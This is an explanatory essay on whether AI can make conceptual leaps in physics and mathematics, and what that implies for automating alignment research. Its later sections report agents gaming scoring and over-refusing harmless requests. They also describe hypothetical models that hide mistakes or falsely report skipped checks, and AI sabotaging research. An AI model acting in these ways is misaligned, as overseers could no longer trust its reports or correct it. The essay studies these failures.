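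*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a language model that was given a figure about the lasting distortions gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the equations had the same structure as a method cosmologists use to map mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer claims only that one such case refutes the view that every abduction needs a body. Both structures were already in the literature, so the model found an identity between known things. Einstein's equivalence principle can also be described as an identity, between gravity and acceleration, but he went on to conclude that gravity slows clocks and bends light.

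A text-only program can easily simulate the elevator. If the floor accelerates at 10 metres per second squared and an object starts 1.25 metres above it, they meet after half a second, whatever the object is made of. The hard part was deciding to treat the match with gravity as a law of nature, and Zahavy does not explain why that would require physical sensation.

### Tests and explanations of the missing ability

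Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to make part of the jump measurable. They gave models incomplete structures with an obvious completion, then added conditions that ruled it out. In the simplest case, a chain runs from one element to another through a hidden set. The obvious answer is a hidden set with one element. The added conditions limit the set to at most three elements and require an operation that swaps some of them but leaves the one attached to the chain in place. The only solution is one fixed element and two that trade places.

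On a longer version of this task, three leading models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 attempts when they were not given the conditions, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 when they were. Language models can therefore abandon a default answer and construct something that was not in the data. However, the researchers acknowledge that they supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein, by contrast, had to work out which conditions a theory of gravity should satisfy.

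In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree with Zahavy that no AI has yet produced a new framework in physics, but see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. They think the difficulty is judging which strange ideas deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, and training pushes language models towards the consensus of a field. If this is right, different training could help even without a simulated body, whereas Zahavy's explanation implies that it could not. Neither side has yet run an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

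### A model whose knowledge stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this more directly by training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it reaches general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He suggested this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*.

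The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published his idea about falling observers in 1907 and a paper on how gravity bends light in 1911, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read the principle that Zahavy considers the jump. The model would still have to connect that principle with curved geometry, as Einstein did in 1912, and find the equations. The training text would have to stop in 1906 to test whether a model could come up with the original idea.

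Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. Zhang reports that Hla gave the model the elevator thought experiment and descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers failed, and they tended to imitate the style of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

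The answer about pulses is some evidence of a conceptual leap, but weak evidence. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, so the model may have borrowed the idea. Einstein's 1905 proposal was also much more specific. He said that each quantum carries an energy proportional to the light's frequency. This explains why bluer light ejects faster electrons while brighter light only ejects more of them, which the idea of "separate pulses" does not predict.

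Hla's prompts also supplied part of the answer. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and he knew which ones would lead to quantum theory and relativity.

### Leaks, small models and scarce text

The language model talkie shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out of such a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals and patents. It can't be used for Hassabis's test because general relativity was well known by then. Its developers hope to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a computing machine.

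When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws with a few wrong dates. Zhang reports that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Newer text leaks into the training data because archives misdate some documents and digitisation mixes old text with new, such as when a scan of an old book includes a modern preface.

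Most text from after 1930 seems to be missing from talkie's training data. Levine and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, and it was lower for events after 1930. But a single leaked page about Einstein could spoil a test of whether the model can arrive at relativity on its own. A success would be weak evidence until someone had searched the training text for the answer.

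Failures are hard to interpret for a different reason: the models are weak. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie was trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cut-off of 1911 would leave less text. Their current collection is also mainly in English, while much of the early work on relativity was in German.

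The team also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. The developers suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic.

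One of their experiments tested whether talkie could learn something from outside its period, the programming language Python. They showed it several short programs and asked for new ones. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model at this level would probably fail at ordinary physics problems from 1911 too. Testers should check that first, because if a model cannot follow the physics of its time, its failure to go beyond that physics tells them nothing about conceptual leaps.

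Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing models in invented worlds with hidden laws as an alternative. Researchers can test the strongest current models this way, since no text about the invented laws exists. The simulated rooms and worlds described earlier are tests of this kind, but so far their hidden laws have mostly been variations on familiar physics.

### Points at distance one

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid leakage because nobody has written down the answers. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

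In a square grid of n points with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts each point at distance 1 from those that are 1 step away in one direction and 8 in the other, or 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Each point away from the edge then has 16 such neighbours, which gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

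OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved this. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the proof shows that for some fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

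Value the Markets' *AI Breakthrough in Mathematics* identifies two of the tools as infinite class field towers and the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. A class field tower is a chain of number systems, each containing the one before, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that some of these chains never end. The towers connect to Erdős's problem because a grid is itself a number system, consisting of the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The towers presumably provide richer systems to use in place of the grid.

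The point arrangements are therefore new, as is the idea of building them from towers, but the towers themselves were decades old. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Vafa's co-authors on the orbit experiments, told *Nature* that the proof was real conceptual progress. In Zhang's account, he said that the model had combined ideas from the literature but had also introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. The article does not name the abstractions, so it offers his expert judgement of the proof but no specific definitions for others to examine.

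### New examples and new kinds of object

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* describes the result in its December 2026 article "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?". The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform the vectors of a space. If you rotate ordinary space around a vertical axis, the axis stays where it is, so it is an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must leave some such part invariant, apart from the zero vector alone and the whole space. (The precise version concerns closed subspaces of a separable complex space.)

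The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a new object, an operator with no invariant subspace of this kind. But mathematicians already had the definition it satisfies, and by the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with the same property on other infinite-dimensional spaces. It will take longer to find out whether the construction contains a definition worth reusing.

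Many of the best-known AI results in mathematics are counterexamples, as Gowers (2026) noted in August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, though he added that language models can also prove difficult theorems. Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, guesses that the models do best where the right method is to try many ideas, not necessarily very new ones, until one works. He reports that experts are often amazed by a result, then find on closer reading that a suitable person with the right small hint could have found it. He expected his post to become outdated quickly.

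In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) takes the view that current systems can find new members of a known kind of object but cannot invent a new kind. His example of inventing a new kind is the work of Évariste Galois, who asked why some equations of the fifth degree have solutions in terms of roots while others do not. Galois attached to each equation a group, the set of permitted ways to rearrange its solutions, and showed that the group's structure gives the answer, which no list of solvable equations would have provided.

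One of Gangloff's own examples makes this distinction less clear. He counts Gerhard Frey's contribution to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a deep creative step. Frey used a hypothetical counterexample to the theorem to define an elliptic curve, a kind of object mathematicians had long studied. His new idea was that this particular curve mattered. The unit-distance proof similarly used towers of number systems to place points in a plane, so it is hard to see why Frey's step should count and the model's should not.

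Gangloff also suggests that a new concept can be recognised afterwards because it tends to be short and makes other results possible. None of the AI results has had much time to pass this test. People may also be the ones who extract the concept from an AI result. Shalyt and colleagues recount that Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomials. The counterexample's construction was opaque at first, but mathematicians worked backwards to a geometric explanation and generalised it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, would say that this later work was the real mathematics, because he regards human understanding as the product of the field and theorems as what it leaves behind.

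### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions, however strange those definitions are. According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, a formal version of the invariant subspace proof passed such checkers, so mathematicians can rely on the result before they understand why the operator behaves as it does. They only have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

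A proof checker cannot establish that a new physical framework is correct, because a framework can be consistent and still be wrong. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity and in which all bodies fall at the same rate. A proof checker could have confirmed its derivations as easily as Einstein's. But Nordström's theory predicted that gravity does not bend starlight, and astronomers who observed the solar eclipse of 1919 found that it does.

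Shalyt and colleagues similarly point out that Lean can prove that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms but is not designed to detect that the axioms need replacing. They propose a "reverse" prover, in which an AI suggests temporary axioms, derives their consequences and revises the axioms when those consequences conflict with data or one another. Such a prover would have exposed the conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity. Consistency alone could not have settled the choice between Einstein's and Nordström's theories of gravity, although Mercury's orbit already favoured Einstein's in 1915.

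Even in mathematics, a proof checker verifies only that a proof is correct. It would have accepted Galois's theorems without indicating that groups would become important in geometry and physics. But usefulness is easier to measure in mathematics, because a definition is always an abbreviation that can be written out in full. Mathematicians can therefore count how much a definition shortens existing proofs and how often later proofs use it. Physicists can measure the reuse of a concept in the same way, but they also need observations to find out whether it describes the world.

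## What this implies for automating alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to check that they do. Many people in the field hope that AI can do much of this work. Whether it can depends partly on how much of the work resembles fitting a formula to a table of data, rather than deciding which columns the table should have.

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results:

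- **"Number go up" research** has an agreed number to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users.
- **Empirical research** depends on experiments that people still have to interpret, as in most of biology and physics.
- **Conceptual research** offers neither experiments nor formal proofs, so people can only think and argue about it. Deciding what evidence would show that an AI system is safe is an example.

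Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual research, because people have a poor record of judging it. Philosophers and political thinkers disagree widely and persistently, while scientists settle many of their disputes.

Carlsmith leaves general relativity out of his category, although it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. Zahavy doubts that a language model could produce such a theory at all. Carlsmith worries that even if an AI produced a good idea about alignment, people might be unable to tell it from a bad one.

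### Nine agents and one number

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment at the "number go up" end of this range. It concerned how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and a strong model for the system they supervise. The strong model learned from the weak model's answers, some of which were wrong. Ideally, it would learn the intended task without copying the mistakes.

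The researchers scored each method by the **performance gap recovered**:

(S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and C is the score the strong model would reach by learning from correct answers. If W is 60 and C is 80, a method that raises S to 70 recovers 0.5 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then set up nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that could run code, share findings on a forum and submit any method to a server for scoring. After five more days, the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

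The agents had found this method on chat tasks. It scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. That was a single trial with a simple scoring method, so it does not rule out better results. But Anthropic says its agents tended to exploit features of the models and data they had, much as a formula search can fit the noise in one table.

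People also influenced which ideas the agents explored by giving each one a different vague suggestion to start from, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, all nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human baseline.

### Ten failures that people had already defined

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Researchers had already defined each behaviour and built tests for it. The last column shows what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

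| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
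| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure is a geometric mean over three to five tests, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80, 80 and 5 per cent of the gap on three tests scores 32 per cent, although the ordinary average is 55. If any test shows no improvement, the score is zero.

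Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score, then started again. This produced about 150 scored methods for a typical failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

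Using several tests mattered a lot. When the researchers scored a team on only one prompt-injection test, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed the gap by 2.0 per cent and widened it by 11.9 per cent, so it had raised the score on the first test without improving resistance to prompt injection in general.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On three failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. An agent could notice this problem and fix it on its next attempt.

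The agents also benefited from making more attempts. Suppose the scores of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve. The best of 150 ideas would then score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score only about one standard deviation above it. Anthropic reports that six researchers' ideas for reducing deception closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 per cent across several runs. This comparison helps in deciding how to divide the work, but it does not show that an agent's typical idea is better than a person's.

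In a further experiment, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. This result is much more encouraging than April's production trial, at least for the failures the audit measures.

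In both studies some agents also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

### What the agents proposed

Chen and colleagues sorted all 1,601 proposed methods by type and found that, for each failure, the agents mostly converged on one approach from the published literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of proposals trained the model on those of its own answers that did not give in to the user. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On two failures, though, the agents switched to preference optimisation midway because it had begun to score better.

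The winning method for deception is a good example of what they added. It builds pairs of passages that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to correct the false statement and continue normally after the true one, which keeps it from learning to contradict whatever a user writes. The best human idea was also to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, but it concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in.

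The agents named their method "truth-conditional continuation routing". It combines known parts in a new way, so it resembles a new formula. If other researchers start using the matched pairs as a standard component, the method will also be somewhat like a derived quantity.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to push the agents away from familiar ideas. A language model rated how surprising each proposal was in light of the literature, and the agents could test only those that scored above 60 out of 100. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The best human ideas for these failures scored 36 and 41. Some rise was to be expected because the same kind of judge screened the proposals and rated the winners.

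In audits that the agents had not been optimising for, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model. Novelty therefore helped the agents search more widely, but it did not indicate which unusual ideas were good.

### The same division of labour as in law discovery

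These experiments have the same structure as a formula search:

| | Finding Kepler's third law | Making a model less deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Given variables | Distance and period | Answers with and without pressure |
| Permitted steps | Products, ratios, powers | Ways of training a model and building data |
| Score | Accuracy and length | Share of the gap closed on several tests |
| Result | P²/d³ is constant | A training method |

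In both cases, people supplied the variables and the score. The agents had much more freedom than PySR, because they could write any training program that obeyed the rules. But they could not have improved the definition of deception, because their briefing fixed it and a better one would not have raised their score.

Restricting the permitted steps affects the agents much as it does a formula search. On sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited one team to imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The agents could build any examples they liked, but their best method closed only 4.5 per cent of the gap. A second team could also train the model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to each word, and it reached 18.7 per cent. The unrestricted team reached 26.4 per cent. These are single runs, so only the large differences are informative. They suggest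 the agents depended on having the right kind of step available, as BACON did when it needed sines.

Leaving a variable out of the score causes a different problem. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a larger model, and the researchers rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. The highest-scoring version closed more of the gap than the best accepted one on nine of the ten failures, but it failed the check on refusals, as did 69 of the 73 rejected versions. The agents would have returned this less helpful model if people had not thought beforehand to check for refusals of harmless requests.

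### Defining deception and corrigibility

Suppose that nobody had defined deception, and an agent had to work out what the word should mean for an AI system. One of the tests behind the August results, called MASK, compares a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. If the model normally gives Canberra as the capital of Australia but switches to Sydney when a user offers a tip, the test counts a lie. This is a sensible definition, but it doesn't settle every case:

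| What the model does | Contradicts its neutral answer? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls Sydney the capital after a user offers a tip | Yes | Yes |
| Speaks a false line as a character in a play | Yes | Most people would say no |
| Reports that every check it ran succeeded, having skipped one it expected to fail | No | Most people would say yes |
| Repeats a flattering falsehood that training has led it to believe | No | People would disagree |

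If someone filled in the last column, a program could search for a definition that fits it. People could fill in the clear cases, but they would disagree about the last row because they have different ideas of what deception is. Collecting more answers would remove random noise but not this disagreement.

The search would also lack the variables it needs. Most accounts of deception refer to what the speaker believes and intends, and the data has no column for either. Researchers can look for beliefs and intentions inside the network, but its activity may fit many different sets of variables equally well. MASK avoids part of the problem by treating the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. A person chose that definition, and because of it the test misses the model that skipped a check.

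Researchers who pick a plausible score too early can end up rewarding the wrong behaviour. For example, they might measure corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, by the share of corrections a model accepts. If model A makes ten mistakes, reports them all and accepts nine of the ten corrections, it scores 90 per cent. Model B also makes ten mistakes but hides nine, so it receives one correction, accepts it and scores 100 per cent. An agent trying to improve this score would choose B, even though people could correct only one of its mistakes, compared with nine of A's.

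Adding a variable for the share of mistakes that a model reports would fix this example, but it would not catch a model that reports every mistake and then talks people out of correcting them. Each fix requires someone to notice a behaviour that the current variables leave out, as Semmelweis did with the doctors' hands.

For this reason, *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups test design with conceptual research, even though researchers now design tests alongside their experiments and often find this the hardest part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some alignment failures are too new or too rare to have a test, which leaves their agents with nothing to improve.

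In November the nonprofit evaluator METR tested current models on something close to this missing step. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how public models perform on tasks involved in AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and both relied on human judgement of what is good, but they are closer to conceptual alignment research than the benchmarks on which models do best.

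### Whether many attempts can replace judgement

Anthropic suggests that AI systems could make up for weak "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, by trying many more ideas. Agents could run a hundred experiments to find the one that an experienced researcher might have picked at the start.

The August study partly supports this. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by human researchers and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference to the final scores. Starting from an expert's idea seems to help little when a task has a reliable score and cheap experiments.

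But agents can make many attempts and still search narrowly. In one test, the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, while other teams started from one idea or none. The researchers measured variety in bits, where 3 bits would mean that eight families of method were equally common. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, and those with one started at 1.5. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and all the teams later fell to about 0.4 bits, meaning nearly every proposal came from the same family.

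Extra attempts also stopped improving the results. In a week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the best version appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 versions beat it. The team that could only train by imitation and build its own data proposed more methods than any other team working on sycophancy in that comparison, but came last.

The larger difficulty is that these attempts all produced a score, whereas somebody would have to read a thousand definitions of deception to judge them. A language model could rank the definitions, but in the study of AI research ideas, ratings given before an experiment were a poor guide to ratings given afterwards, and a definition may have no experiment to correct its ranking. Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Making many attempts can therefore replace some of the judgement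 about which method to try, but not the judgement about what to measure.

### Whether experiments can help automate the rest

Carlsmith has a more promising reply. He accepts that conceptual work is hard to evaluate, and proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to improve how people evaluate everything else.

People can judge research by examining the work or by considering how far they trust whoever produced it. Automated experiments could help with both. To help people examine work, agents could test ways of splitting a difficult question into easier ones or of having AI systems argue opposite sides. To find out when an AI system deserves trust, agents could study how it behaves on problems with known answers and what happens inside its network.

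A simple version would go like this:

1. Collect questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges do not.
2. Have people judge AI-written answers on their own, and then with some form of AI help.
3. Keep the kinds of help that make people's judgements more accurate.
4. Use that help on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The first three steps can be scored, so agents like those in the August study could try thousands of variations. The fourth rests on the assumption that what works on known questions also works on unknown ones. Anthropic has similarly suggested using better ways of learning from weak teachers to train agents to judge "fuzzier" tasks.

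The April results are a warning about that last step. The agents' second-best method worked on chat and mathematics but made results worse on code. The researchers noticed because the code tasks had right answers. If the third subject had been the meaning of corrigibility, the same failure could have gone unnoticed.

Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are harder in fields such as philosophy, where the truth is less accessible. He also doubts that splitting up a question always helps. A large team without physics training probably could not judge a new result in string theory, even if each member received only a small part of it.

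Researchers could test the fourth step at least partly. Carlsmith points out that some alignment research, including work on deceptive models, began as theory and became testable as AI systems improved. Researchers could ask an AI judge to rate the early theoretical proposals, then compare its ratings with what later experiments found. They would have to keep those findings out of the judge's training data, the same problem anyone faces in testing a model on the physics of 1911.

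His goal is also more modest than solving alignment. He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts and that people can trust to do it. He is cautiously optimistic that building them will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, people could put off much of the conceptual work until they have these systems to help with it.

This plan is riskier if the AI systems have hidden aims, because they could sabotage their research. Carlsmith expects people to catch sabotage more easily in experiments than in conceptual arguments, so the plan would depend on the systems' honesty most in conceptual work.

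### Whether a gradual transition helps

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that an automated alignment researcher will come from many small improvements to existing models. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts that people used to read. Each improvement gives researchers a chance to adjust their safeguards. They should also be able to understand what a human-level AI researcher does, because it would work in their own field.

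Leike acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success, and made little progress. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks, but he thinks there are ways around the problem. Many areas of alignment already have a measure, such as the performance gap recovered. In others, people could write a scoring guide and revise it whenever the agents find a loophole. They could also train models on examples of good research taste, or let the models try many things and repeat the most interesting results.

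He adds that decisions based on taste currently take up very little of a researcher's time. Automating the other work could therefore make research much faster, but only up to a point. If a project takes nine weeks of programming and experiments and one week of deciding what to measure, agents that do the nine weeks' work in a tenth of the time would cut the total from ten weeks to 1.9. Deciding what to measure would then take up more than half of the project, which would still last a week even if the agents did their part instantly.

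A more serious objection, raised in a reader's comment on Leike's essay, is that copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistake. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, however many judges there are. Repeating an experiment has the same limitation, because it can show that a method really lowers the score on a deception test, but not that the test measures deception.

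The transition may also be faster than Leike's picture suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November and based on 11 weeks of research inside the company, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

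The words "well-specified" matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had found the same pattern in public data. It identifies three measures on which progress has sped up, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

These findings strengthen the case for automating the measurable part of alignment research, because that part could speed up along with model development. They also mean people may have less time to revise their definitions and tests between model generations. Gradual gains in ability help only if people can still notice when a measure has stopped working.

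### Recognising an unfamiliar concept

Agents might eventually propose a concept that is correct but unlike anything in the literature. Anthropic uses the term "alien science" for the worrying case, in which AI systems produce ideas and results that people can no longer verify.

People can test an unfamiliar idea before it feels natural to them, as they could with Torricelli's idea of a sea of air. Carlsmith suggests that people may be able to test much of the understanding needed for safe AI in this way, as they could for rockets and nuclear reactors.

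Suppose an agent finds a quantity q inside a language model and proposes it as a better concept than "lying". Nobody has a name for q, but researchers could ask several things about it:

- Is q high in cases that everybody regards as deception, and low in fiction and honest mistakes?
- Does it predict misleading behaviour that played no part in finding it, such as leaving a failed check out of a report?
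- Can they measure the same quantity in models built by other companies?
- If they reduce q, does the model mislead people less in all these settings, without refusing more or becoming vague?

If the answers were yes, q would work in several kinds of experiment, as mass does. Researchers could then rely on it before they fully understood it. The tests would also rule out some false candidates. For example, a quantity that only tracked whether a user was applying pressure might do well on MASK but would fail to detect the false report.

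Good answers would still leave two questions open. The first is which behaviour people should object to. No measurement can settle whether a comforting falsehood is acceptable, or how readily an AI system should obey a correction it has good reason to think is mistaken. People would have to decide, though agents could lay out the options and their consequences.

The second question is whether the concept will hold for more capable systems. Physicists could carry a barometer up a mountain to test Torricelli's idea of a sea of air. Alignment researchers need to know how q will behave in models that do not exist yet, some of which may be much better at noticing when people are testing them. They can check q on each new model, but people may already depend on q holding by the time the most important check is possible.
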